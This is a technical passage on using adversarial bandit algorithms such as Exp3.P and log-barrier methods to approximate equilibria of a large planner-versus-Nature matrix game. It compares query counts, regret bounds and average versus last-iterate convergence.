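The rewards must lie between known limits $a$ and $b$ so that the program can rescale them to between 0 and 1. In the original units, every regret bound is multiplied by $b-a$. Auer and colleagues note this for Exp3, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) states the bound of Exp3.P in the same form. If the planner allows for costs between 0 and 100 billion but all costs turn out to lie between 40 and 50 billion, the guarantee is ten times weaker than necessary.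 Limits that are too narrow are worse, because a payoff outside them invalidates the proof. With a noisy simulator, the limits must cover the individual samples as well as the averages. Cutting off extreme samples keeps the payoffs within the limits, but it changes the averages and therefore the game.

When the policies hardly differ within any scenario, a learner who sees every payoff can have less regret, even if some scenarios are much better than others overall. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* that bandit learners cannot benefit from this in general. A bandit learner sees only one payoff per round, so it cannot tell whether a high payoff came from a good policy or a good scenario.

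## How many simulations the guarantee requires

The duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two regrets divided by the number of rounds, and Exp3.P bounds both regrets in a single run. These results give a number of simulations that guarantees a chosen precision. For Liu and Teytaud's power-system game, that number is in the billions, and it is smaller than the number of matrix entries only if the planner accepts a coarse approximation.

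### The count from the Exp3.P bound

Each round costs one query, because both learners use the payoff of the same simulator run. Suppose the planner wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. Each of the two regret bounds may then fail with probability $\delta=0.025$. With the constant 5.15 from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the gap is at most

$$\frac{5.15}{\sqrt T}\Big(\sqrt{K\ln(K/\delta)}+\sqrt{S\ln(S/\delta)}\Big).$$

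Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T=\frac{5.15^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sqrt{K\ln(K/\delta)}+\sqrt{S\ln(S/\delta)}\Big)^2 .$$

For a fixed $\delta$, the number of queries is of order $(K\log K+S\log S)/\varepsilon^2$, because the square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares. This bound grows much more slowly than the number of entries in the matrix, which is $K\times S$.

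With $K=59{,}049$ and $S=19{,}683$, the two square roots are about 931 and 517. Their sum times 5.15 is about 7,456, and the square of that is 55.6 million. The planner therefore needs 55.6 million queries divided by $\varepsilon^2$:

| Precision $\varepsilon$ | Queries with Exp3.P | Multiple of the 1.16 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 618 million | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 billion | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.56 billion | 4.8 |
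| 0.05 | 22.2 billion | 19 |
| 0.01 | 556 billion | 478 |

The bound is smaller than the number of entries only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.22, more than a fifth of the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes. With fewer than 56 million rounds, the bound only limits the gap to some value above 1, which guarantees nothing because the gap can never exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

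The query count grows with the square of the constant, so a smaller constant reduces it considerably. With the constant of about 2.83 that Neu proved for Exp3-IX, the planner needs 16.8 million$/\varepsilon^2$ queries, or 1.7 billion at a precision of 0.1. The break-even point falls from 0.22 to 0.12.

The bound is not useful for small games. For the example with three policies and two scenarios, it requires about 121,000 queries at a precision of 0.1, although the table has only six entries. A game with equally many policies and scenarios needs about 167,000 of each before the number of queries Exp3.P requires at that precision falls below the number of entries.

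If the simulator is deterministic, the program can store each payoff and look it up when the same pair recurs. The simulator then never runs more than 1.16 billion times, however long the learners play. But once the table is nearly full, the planner might as well complete it and solve the linear program exactly.

### Why a sample of the matrix can be enough

The guarantee covers every scenario, although a run may never try most combinations of policy and scenario. This is possible because an equilibrium depends on average rewards. A policy is judged by its average reward against Nature's mixture, $R(k,q)$, which the planner can estimate from random draws. The number of draws needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the number of scenarios.

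Checking a given pair $(p,q)$ takes about 227 million queries, or about a fifth of the matrix. For each policy, the planner draws about 2,935 scenarios from $q$, runs the simulator on each and averages the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of such averages, there is at least a 97.5% chance that no policy's true average exceeds its estimate by more than 0.05. This takes 173 million queries. The same check on the scenarios, with about 2,716 policies drawn from $p$ for each, takes 53 million. With probability at least 95%, the true gap then exceeds the estimated gap by at most 0.1.

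Finding a good pair takes more work than checking one, but the same idea applies. *A sublinear-time randomized approximation algorithm for matrix games* (Grigoriadis and Khachiyan, 1995) gave a randomised variant of fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player keeps giving the best reply to the opponent's past moves. In the version for the planner's game, the program keeps exponential weights for the policies and the scenarios. In each round it draws one policy and one scenario, reads the full row and column they select, and updates all the weights. For a fixed precision, its running time is of order $(K+S)\log(K+S)$, far below the $K\times S$ steps needed to read the whole of a large matrix.

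We can estimate how many simulations this kind of method needs from the Hedge bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, the corresponding bound for Nature, and an allowance for the random draws. At a precision of 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 14,000 rounds are enough. Each round reads 78,731 entries, so the total is about 1.1 billion queries, a fifth of what Exp3.P's bound requires. In *Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Games*, Auger, Liu and colleagues (2014) give the same order of running time, $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$, for both approaches when each side has $K$ actions. They point out that learners working separately on rows and columns can also handle random rewards.

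When simulations are slow, whether they can run in parallel matters as much as how many are needed. Exp3.P has to finish each simulation before it can draw the next pair. At one millisecond per simulation, 5.56 billion rounds take 64 days, and at one second they take 176 years. A method that reads whole rows and columns can spread the 78,731 runs of a round over many machines, and Grigoriadis and Khachiyan designed theirs for parallel computers. With one machine for each run in a round and an hour per simulation, 14,000 rounds take about 1.6 years.

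### Lower limits on the number of queries

Any method needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of policies $K$. Suppose one policy earns 1 in every scenario and all the others earn 0. The value of the game is 1, and a strategy that rarely plays the good policy guarantees almost nothing. A program has to try about half the policies on average before it finds the good one. The same argument, using one scenario that is bad for every policy, shows that the number of queries must also grow at least in proportion to the number of scenarios $S$.

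Higher precision requires more simulations. Ito and colleagues note, citing Klein and Young (1999), that two bandit learners cannot improve on a gap of order $\sqrt{(K+S)/T}$ in the worst case. Up to a constant factor, a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $(K+S)/\varepsilon^2$ simulations, or 7.9 million for the planner at a precision of 0.1. The bound for Exp3.P is about 700 times higher because of its logarithm and larger constants.

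All of these savings depend on random queries, as Grigoriadis and Khachiyan observed. Fearnley and Savani prove that in a game with $k$ actions on each side and rewards of 0 or 1, a deterministic method needs at least $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}k^2$ queries to reach a precision of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, provided that $k$ is larger than $2/\varepsilon$. For a precision of 0.1, that is a fifth of all entries. At a precision of exactly one half, $2k-1$ queries are enough.

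### Noisy entries

Random weather in the simulator barely changes the number of queries Exp3.P needs. Accounting for this noise adds two events that may fail, so each of the four events gets a failure probability of 0.0125. At a precision of 0.1, the number of queries rises from 5.56 to 5.84 billion. Nearly all of the increase comes from splitting the failure probability among more events, and the noise itself adds less than 0.0001 to the gap.

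Noise is a much bigger problem for a planner who wants to estimate the whole matrix. If every estimated entry is within 0.05 of its true value, the equilibrium of the estimated game has a gap of at most 0.1 in the true game. Guaranteeing this accuracy with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 4,900 runs per entry, given 1.16 billion entries and rewards that can range from 0 to 1. The following table compares the methods at a precision of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

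| Method | Queries, exact simulator | Queries, noisy simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry, then the linear program | 1.16 billion | 5.7 trillion |
| Hedge on whole rows and columns | 1.1 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Exp3.P | 5.6 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Exp3-IX | 1.7 billion | 1.8 billion |

The linear program gives an exact equilibrium when the simulator is exact, so the comparison in the left-hand column is unfair to it. In the right-hand column, it needs almost 1,000 times as many simulations as Exp3.P. This ratio is the same at every precision because both counts grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the break-even point of 0.22 applies only to exact simulators.

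However, if the weather moves each pair's reward only within a band of width 0.01, one run per entry is accurate enough, and the total returns to 1.16 billion runs. A planner can estimate the noise by simulating a few hundred pairs several times each before choosing a method.

### Why a run may need fewer queries than the bound

The bound holds for every game and every opponent, and it adds up five sources of regret as if each were at its worst. For the planner's policies, Exp3.P's bound is about $19.7\sqrt{KT}$, some 400 times the earlier lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}/20$. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the regret bound's constant, so the query counts implied by the two bounds differ by a factor of roughly 156,000. The number needed for a worst-case game lies between those two counts, and an ordinary game may need fewer.

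The opponent in the simulation is also less dangerous than the one in the proof. An adversary can force regret of order $\sqrt T$ on any learner, but it can lose payoff by doing so. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, describe such an adversary for rock-paper-scissors. It causes the regret by playing unpredictably unbalanced moves, and loses a fixed amount per round. Nature's algorithm in the simulation is itself designed for low regret, so it does not keep sacrificing payoff to increase the decision maker's regret.

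The polling check measures the gap of the strategies that a run produced, so the planner doesn't have to rely on such arguments. The program draws a scenario from Nature's average strategy by picking a past round at random and using its scenario. Suppose that after 100 million rounds the check puts the gap at 0.05. After a total of 327 million queries, the planner knows with 95% confidence that the true gap is at most 0.15. Exp3.P's bound requires 2.5 billion queries for the same assurance. A planner who intends to check several times has to divide the 5% chance of error among the checks. If the measured gap is still too large, the learners can continue from where they stopped, though they need adjustments for an unknown run length.

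### Methods that read the whole matrix

When the planner can compute all 1.16 billion entries of the payoff matrix, bandit learning is the wrong method. A linear program gives the exact equilibrium, and if it is too large to solve, faster approximate methods can use the stored matrix.

Learning is also faster when each player sees the expected payoff of all its actions against the opponent's current mixture. In optimistic Hedge, both players use exponential weights but count the latest payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next ones. Their regrets stay below a constant of order $\log(KS)$ however long they play, so the gap shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. Ten times the precision therefore takes ten times as many rounds, while Exp3.P needs a hundred times as many.

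Tsuchiya (2026) proves in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that no deterministic pair of learners can do substantially better when both sides have equally many actions. The proof builds the matrix while the learners play. After each round it adds a small matrix that leaves all earlier feedback unchanged, so the learners would have made the same moves had they faced the final matrix from the start. Each addition increases the regret by a constant, but each round also rules out about half of the remaining actions that could serve as benchmarks. The construction can therefore continue for only about $\log_2$ of the number of actions. In the planner's game, such learners need at least 30 rounds for a precision of 0.01. The logarithmic bound does not apply to games with only two scenarios, because both players can then keep their regrets below a constant for any number of policies.

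Thirty rounds can't be compared directly with billions of simulations, because each round uses the entire matrix to compute every policy's expected payoff against a mixture of all scenarios. Researchers call this computation a matrix-vector product and count it as one query. For many years the best methods needed a number of products proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) lowers this to about $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$, while the best lower bound at the time was about $\varepsilon^{-2/5}$.

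*Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (2023) shows that a single matrix-vector product can reveal the full reward matrix if all rewards come from a known countable set. With rewards of 0 and 1, for example, Nature could play its scenarios with probabilities proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The binary digits of each policy's average would then list its rewards in order. Nobody could read 19,683 binary digits from a simulator's output, but the example shows why the number of matrix-vector products indicates little about the number of simulations.

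If the matrix is in memory, random sampling can save arithmetic. The algorithm in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Games* occasionally reads the whole matrix and uses sampled corrections in between. Up to logarithmic factors, it takes $N + \sqrt{Nn}/\varepsilon$ steps, where $N$ is the number of nonzero entries and $n$ is the larger of the two dimensions. For the planner, it is faster than purely random methods only at precisions finer than about 0.007. At a precision of 0.001, it takes about 9.4 billion steps, compared with more than a trillion for methods that use the whole matrix at every iteration. These savings are only in computing steps. The number of simulations stays at 1.16 billion, which matters more when each one takes an hour.

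### Using the actions of both players

Exp3.P is uncoupled, meaning that each learner uses only its own payoffs and doesn't need to be told that it has an opponent. This restriction makes sense for rival firms or poker players, but a planner's program runs both sides. It can therefore record the payoff for each policy and scenario in the matrix, or choose the next pair with a single coupled algorithm.

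The most direct way to use this information is UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which O'Donoghue and colleagues adapt to matrix games. The program keeps an average for every cell, adds a bonus that shrinks as the cell receives more observations, and plays the equilibrium of this optimistic matrix in each round. Such methods beat Exp3 in the small random games described earlier, but their regret bound grows like $\sqrt{KST}$, while Exp3.P's grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the planner's matrix, UCB's bound on Nash regret takes about 39 trillion rounds to fall to 0.1 per round, and every round would require solving a game with 1.16 billion entries. Knowing which cell a payoff belongs to helps when the program can visit every cell many times, but in the planner's game it can't visit most cells even once.

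How a program uses the stored payoffs also matters. Thompson sampling, which works well for ordinary bandits, draws a random matrix consistent with the observations and plays the equilibrium of that matrix. O'Donoghue and colleagues construct a game with two actions per side and one unknown entry in which this fails. An opponent who knows the game never plays the row containing the unknown entry, so the learner never observes it and loses one unit in a quarter of the rounds forever. O'Donoghue and colleagues leave open whether the problem can arise when both players use the method and have the same information, as they would in the planner's program.

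In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025) study simpler coupled methods. Explore-then-commit tries every pair of actions equally often, estimates the matrix, and then plays the estimated equilibrium for the rest of the run. Another method drops pairs as soon as the data show they are unlikely to be close to an equilibrium. Its regret is of order $\log(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how far the other pairs are from equilibrium.

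Both methods look only for pure equilibria, in which each side plays a single action. The three-policy example has none, so explore-then-commit would have no equilibrium to commit to. The uniform trials query every cell at least once, which already fills the planner's matrix. The $\sqrt T$ bound for explore-then-commit is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its derivation uses a game with two policies and one scenario, which is an ordinary bandit problem without an opponent.

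Maiti and colleagues tested a method that uses the opponent's actions. It first estimates the matrix until it can tell which actions belong to the equilibrium. It then stays close to the estimated equilibrium and makes small corrections after each of the opponent's moves. They compared it with Exp3 and UCB on a game with rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. The runs had up to 100 million rounds, with 128 trials each, and used three opponents, including one that always played a best response. In long runs, the new method had lower Nash regret than Exp3 and UCB against all three opponents. The regret of Exp3 and UCB grew roughly like $\sqrt T$, while the new method's regret grew more and more slowly.

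Their explanation applies to any learner that observes only its own payoffs. In the game with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), an opponent who mixes the columns evenly makes both rows equally good, so the learner plays both about equally often. The opponent can then shift its mixture by $1/(100\sqrt T)$ towards the left column, which is too little for the learner to notice in $T$ rounds. The learner loses about $\sqrt T/400$ in total relative to the value of the game. A learner who sees which columns the opponent plays can notice the change and adjust.

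For bandit feedback, Maiti and colleagues proved their result only for games with two actions per player. In September 2026, Zhang used the $\log^2T$ algorithm described earlier to extend it to all finite games. That algorithm needs the opponent's actions as input, because without them Nash regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even in some games with two actions per player.

These results are of little use to the planner. Low Nash regret does not make the average strategy safe unless Nature always gives the best reply, and the constants are enormous in large games. Zhang's algorithm treats an entry as if it had the maximum payoff until it has seen that entry about 23,300 times, for the planner's game and a run of a billion rounds. The resulting bound on the loss from learning the entries is about 54 trillion, more than the learner could possibly lose in that run. Exp3's worse performance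 in a game with four cells is therefore no reason to replace it in a game with a billion cells.

### Games that are easier than the worst case

Some uncoupled learners benefit from easy games without knowing that the game is easy. Ito and colleagues let two copies of Tsallis-INF play each other and bound the pseudo-regret of each player by terms of the form

$$\sqrt{T(|I|+|J|-2)}\;+\;\omega\log T .$$

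Here $|I|$ and $|J|$ are the numbers of policies and scenarios that the equilibrium uses. The constant $\omega$ is the sum of $1/\Delta$ over all unused actions, where $\Delta$ is how much worse an unused action does than the equilibrium actions. In the three-policy example, the equilibrium uses two policies and two scenarios, so the square root contains $2T$. Policy C earns 0.1 less than A and B against Nature's mixture, so it adds 10 to $\omega$.

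If the equilibrium is pure, the regret grows only like $\log T$, without the square root. Ito and colleagues prove that no consistently good method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even a coupled method, in which one program controls both players.

The planner needs a very long run to benefit much from the smaller square-root term, because the many unused actions make the logarithmic term large. Suppose the equilibrium uses ten policies and ten scenarios, and every other action is worse by 0.1. After a billion rounds, the more exact form of the bound gives a regret of about 6.3 million for each player, ignoring constants, compared with 7.7 million for the worst-case rate $\sqrt{KT}$. After 100 billion rounds, the figures are 13 million and 77 million. The bound also applies only to pseudo-regret, so it does not cover the strategies from a single run.

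Their experiments confirm that regret can grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. They used a game with two actions per side in which the equilibrium is closer to a pure one for longer runs, and ran each algorithm 512 times for every run length. The regret of Tsallis-INF grew at close to the predicted rate of $T^{1/3}$. Exp3 stayed near $\sqrt T$, and UCB1, a bandit method designed for payoffs that do not react to the learner, did even worse.

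A second experiment looked for the pure equilibrium of a game with 256 actions per side. After enough rounds, the most frequently played pair is the equilibrium with probability at least 3/4, and repeating the run more times and taking the most common answer makes an error less likely. If every alternative in the planner's game were worse by a gap of 0.1, the guarantee would require about 7.9 million rounds times an unspecified constant, while the full matrix has 1.16 billion entries. Depending on the gaps, the required number of rounds can exceed the best possible number by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. A coupled method that Maiti and colleagues published in 2024 avoids this extra factor.

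Other methods directly exploit an equilibrium that uses few actions. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites a randomised method that finds the unique equilibrium of a game with $n$ actions per side in about $n\log n\cdot k^{4k}$ queries, where $k$ is the number of actions the equilibrium uses. With 59,049 actions and $k=2$, this is about 166 million queries, ignoring constant factors. With $k=3$, it is about 340 billion, roughly a hundred times the number of entries in a square game of that size. The planner doesn't know $k$ in advance, and the gain disappears quickly as $k$ grows.

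Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, repeatedly solve linear programs on noisy samples, first to find which actions the equilibrium uses and then to compute their probabilities. The number of samples grows in proportion to $KS/\varepsilon$, apart from a logarithm and constants that depend on the game. It grows more slowly than Exp3.P's $1/\varepsilon^2$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the factor $KS$ means the method needs at least as many samples as the matrix has entries. The method suits a planner with a few hundred policies and scenarios who needs a precise answer from a noisy simulator. With tens of thousands of each and a precision of 0.1, a method whose sample count grows with $K+S$ needs fewer samples.

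## Which strategy converges: the average or the last

Running two bandit algorithms against each other can produce three different mixed strategies for each player. The first is the average strategy $\hat p$ from the regret proof, which is the frequency with which the player chose each action. The second is the average of the player's probabilities over all rounds, $\bar p=\frac1T\sum_t p_t$, where $p_t$ is the distribution from which the player drew its action in round $t$. The third is the last iterate $p_T$, the distribution used in the final round.

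The regret proof applies exactly to the frequencies $\hat p$. It also applies to the averaged probabilities $\bar p$ with a small additional error, because the difference between each draw and its probabilities averages zero. With a million rounds and the planner's 19,683 scenarios, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality shows that with 99% probability $\bar p$ guarantees at most 0.0027 less than $\hat p$. In short runs $\bar p$ is often the better choice because it excludes the randomness of the draws. For example, if a learner plays heads with probability one half for 100 rounds, $\bar p$ is exactly right, while the frequencies are typically off by 0.05.

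The proof doesn't cover the final probabilities, and in simple games they can be very bad.

### Matching pennies, round by round

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The decision maker earns 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, so the only equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time. Let $x$ be the decision maker's probability of heads and $y$ Nature's. The duality gap is $|x-\tfrac12|+|y-\tfrac12|$.

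Suppose both players use exponential weights with $\eta=1$ and see the expected payoff of each side of the coin, which removes chance from the example. If both started at one half, they would stay there, so let the decision maker start by showing heads with probability $x=0.8$ and Nature with probability $y=0.5$. In round 1 Nature earns 0.8 with tails and 0.2 with heads, so its probability of heads falls to 0.354 in round 2 and 0.231 in round 3. The decision maker now earns more with tails and moves that way too. By round 9 it shows heads only 7% of the time, so Nature moves back towards heads, and both probabilities keep oscillating.

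| Round | Decision maker's heads | Nature's heads | Gap of the current strategies | Gap of the averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.467 | 0.122 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.066 | 0.499 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.558 | 0.971 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 0.987 | 0.558 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.641 | 0.006 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 0.295 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The outward drift follows from the update rule. Let $a=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $b=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ be the players' log-odds of heads. Each round adds $\eta(2y-1)$ to $a$ and subtracts $\eta(2x-1)$ from $b$. The quantity

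$$D=-\ln\big[x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\big]$$

is smallest at the equilibrium and grows without limit as either probability approaches 0 or 1. Its slope is $2x-1$ in the direction of $a$ and $2y-1$ in the direction of $b$, so to first order one round changes it by

$$(2x-1)\,\eta(2y-1)-(2y-1)\,\eta(2x-1)=0 .$$

The terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. $D$ is strictly convex in the log-odds, so after each step it is slightly higher than this estimate. The strategies therefore spiral away from equilibrium, as measured by $D$, whereas infinitely small steps would keep them on a closed loop.

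The same log-odds explain why the average improves. Summing the updates of $a$ shows that Nature's average probability of heads differs from one half by exactly $(a_{T+1}-a_1)/(2\eta T)$. In a long run, each quarter turn adds about $\eta$ to the largest log-odds and takes more rounds than the one before, so the log-odds grow only like $\eta\sqrt{2T}$ and the difference shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{2T}$. After 10,000 rounds it is about 0.007 or less, while the current strategies are almost pure nearly all the time. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but cannot reverse it.

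Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that for a broad family of learning rules that adjust continuously, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different rules. In 2018 James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras showed that exponential weights in discrete rounds, which they call multiplicative weights, moves to the boundary, where some action has probability zero. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) stresses that this happens even when the equilibrium uses every action, and that play then fluctuates erratically near the boundary.

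Sampling actions at random does not solve this problem. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that the strategies used in each round concentrate near pairs of pure strategies, whereas in the equilibrium of matching pennies each player mixes both actions equally. In one of its experiments, with ten strategies per player, regret still grew only like $\sqrt t$, so the average strategies kept improving.

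### Why learning slows down near an equilibrium

Algorithms can be designed so that the final strategies converge, but under bandit feedback they converge more slowly than the average. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that if neither learner sees the other's actions, no pair of learners can guarantee that the gap of their current strategies shrinks faster than about $t^{-1/4}$. The average reaches $t^{-1/2}$. At these rates, making the last iterate ten times more precise takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many for the average.

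Their proof uses a game in which the decision maker picks a row and pays 1 with the probability shown:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Nature's best mixture is half left and half right for any small $\varepsilon$, but the decision maker's best mixture depends on $\varepsilon$. It puts probability 0.588 on row 1 if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.435 if $\varepsilon=-0.05$, so the decision maker has to find out the sign of $\varepsilon$.

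If Nature plays its best mixture, both rows cost exactly one half and the decision maker learns nothing about the unknown $\varepsilon$. If Nature plays left with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, row 1 costs $\tfrac12+\delta/3-2\delta\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ appears only multiplied by $\delta$, the evidence about its sign accumulates like the sum of $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$ over the rounds, where $\delta_t$ is the value of $\delta$ in round $t$. The decision maker therefore learns well only while Nature plays far from its best mixture.

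The exponent follows from this trade-off. Suppose the gap of the current strategies shrinks like $t^{-r}$. Nature's deviation $\delta_t$ must then shrink at least as fast, so the sum of $\delta_t^2$ over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{1-2r}$. The decision maker can therefore recognise the sign of $\varepsilon$ only if $|\varepsilon|$ is larger than about $T^{r-1/2}$, and until it recognises the sign, its own gap may be that large. A gap of $T^{-r}$ is possible only if $r-\tfrac12\le -r$, so $r\le\tfrac14$. If Nature were free to play $\delta=\tfrac12$ throughout, the limit would be the usual $T^{-1/2}$.

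This bound applies to the root mean square of the gap, and it also limits guarantees that must hold with high probability. For the expected gap the best rate is $t^{-1/3}$, because rare bad rounds have little effect on an expectation. Fiegel and colleagues attain both rates with a simple scheme. The two learners share one random number, which determines the rounds in which they run Exp3-IX and those in which they play the average it has produced so far. If they learn in a fraction $t^{-1/3}$ of the rounds, they have about $t^{2/3}$ learning rounds after $t$ rounds. The average then has a gap of about $t^{-1/3}$, and the learning rounds add about the same amount to the expected gap. The scheme still computes the average, and the learners learn nothing from the rounds in which they play it.

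### Methods whose current strategies converge

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, April 2026) proves a last-iterate convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, without a shared random number. The guarantee holds with high probability at every round simultaneously and doesn't require fixing the number of rounds in advance. An algorithm from 2023 had reached only $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability.

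The method changes two things in Exp3. It replaces the exponential update with one derived from the log-barrier $-\sum_k\ln p_k$, a penalty that becomes infinite when any probability reaches zero. Before rescaling, a loss $\ell$ on an action with probability $p$ changes that probability to

$$\frac{p}{1+\eta\,\ell}.$$

A loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.01 gives an estimated loss of 100. With $\eta=0.1$, the log-barrier update reduces the action's probability by 9%, while exponential weights would multiply it by $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. The log-barrier makes a high-probability guarantee possible because it keeps every step small, whereas exponential weights keeps steps small only on average.

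The other change is a bonus of the same form as Exp3.P's, which lowers the estimated loss of every action by $\tau_t/p_t(k)$ in each round. With the bonus, the strategies spiral inwards instead of outwards, but towards the equilibrium of a slightly different game. That equilibrium has a gap of order $\tau_t$ in the original game, so $\tau_t$ has to shrink towards zero. It shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithm, and the learning rate shrinks like $t^{-3/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues do not compute the constants, but expect them to be large in theory and reasonable in practice.

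Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, took a different route and made the average itself the strategy that the players use. Each player runs an ordinary learner internally, but in round $t$ plays the average of everything the learner has proposed so far. The learner needs to know what each action would have earned against the opponent's newest proposal, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, the player can work this out by subtraction:

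$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-\sum_{k<t}u_k ,$$

where $\bar u_t$ lists the payoffs against the opponent's average. In the matching-pennies example, Nature's learner proposes heads with probability 0.5 and then 0.354. In round 2 Nature plays the average, 0.427, so heads earns the decision maker 0.427, and $2\times0.427-0.5=0.354$ recovers the payoff against the newest proposal. With exact payoffs, the last iterate inherits the average's rate of $1/T$ for optimistic Hedge.

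The subtraction multiplies any error in $\bar u_t$ by $t$, so under bandit feedback it takes many rounds to estimate the payoffs accurately enough. Cai and colleagues therefore hold the $t$-th strategy fixed for a number of rounds proportional to $t^4$ and estimate the payoffs from the results. The gap after $t$ such blocks is about $1/t$, but the blocks take about $t^5$ rounds in total, so the gap after $T$ rounds is about $T^{-1/5}$. With 59,049 actions and a failure probability of about 0.01, the tenth block alone lasts about 13 billion rounds.

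The $t^{-1/4}$ limit disappears when the learners see each other's actions. Fiegel and colleagues had noted that the players could then estimate each entry of the matrix separately. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for a method that works in blocks of doubling length. After each block, the method averages the observed payoffs for each entry, adds a log-barrier for each player, and plays the equilibrium of the resulting game throughout the next block.

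They tested it on two security games, with 61 by 21 and 39 by 35 actions, for 10 million rounds and 10 runs each. It had a smaller gap than all five competitors, four of which did not use the opponent's actions. The fifth mixed uniform exploration into the estimated equilibrium, which guarantees only a rate of $t^{-1/4}$. The games are small enough that each of a game's roughly 1,300 cells can receive thousands of observations.

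Even with this information, a learner cannot discard strategies just because they look bad. Hait and colleagues give a game with three actions per player in which judging whether the third pair of actions is an equilibrium requires samples from cells whose own gap exceeds 1. A player who must play well in every round can sample such cells only rarely, but sampling them in a simulator does no harm.

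In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang improved the rate's dependence on the number of actions $d$, reaching $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithms. The algorithm needs no estimate of the matrix and stores only a few lists of $d$ numbers. It also plays averages, and it runs in phases that each start from the previous phase's result. The following table applies the leading terms to the planner's game, with $d=59{,}049$, omitting constants and logarithms.

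| Method | Learners see both actions | Gap at round $t$ | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, averaging | No | $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$ | 5.9 billion |
| Fiegel and colleagues, log-barrier | No | $d^2t^{-1/4}$ | $1.5\times10^{42}$ |
| Hait and colleagues | Yes | $d^2t^{-1/2}$ | $1.2\times10^{21}$ |
| Zhang | Yes | $d^{1/2}t^{-1/2}$ | 5.9 million |

The $d^2$ for the log-barrier method comes from Zhang's reading of that method's proof. The omitted factors matter a great deal. With a failure probability of 0.01, the first phase of Zhang's algorithm lasts at least 2.4 trillion rounds in the planner's game and lowers the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1. Zhang's rewards range from $-1$ to 1, so any pair of strategies has a gap of at most 2. Exp3.P's average needs 5.6 billion rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1 with rewards from 0 to 1.

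### What the planner should return

A planner who runs both players on a computer should return an average. The program can compute it from action frequencies, which take one counter per action, 78,732 in all, and two increments per round. Cai and colleagues point out that last-iterate convergence is trivial for anyone who needs a good strategy only at the end, since they can run any no-regret learner for $T-1$ rounds and output its average in round $T$. This applies to the planner, who won't build a power station based on the strategy from an intermediate round.

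Last-iterate guarantees are worth the trade-off when strategies have consequences during learning. A company setting prices or a ranger service planning patrols bears the consequences of every round in which its strategy is exploitable. These guarantees also help when the strategies are hard to average. Averaging tables of probabilities takes little computation, as Fiegel and colleagues note, but it is unclear how to average strategies that neural networks represent.

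Liu and Teytaud's paper is inconsistent about which strategy Exp3.P should return. Liu and Teytaud write that the recommended mixture is "often the empirical distribution of play", which is the output the regret proof covers. But their printed pseudocode returns $(p_1,\dots,p_K)$, the probabilities used for the last draw. The truncation step then works on whatever Exp3.P returns.

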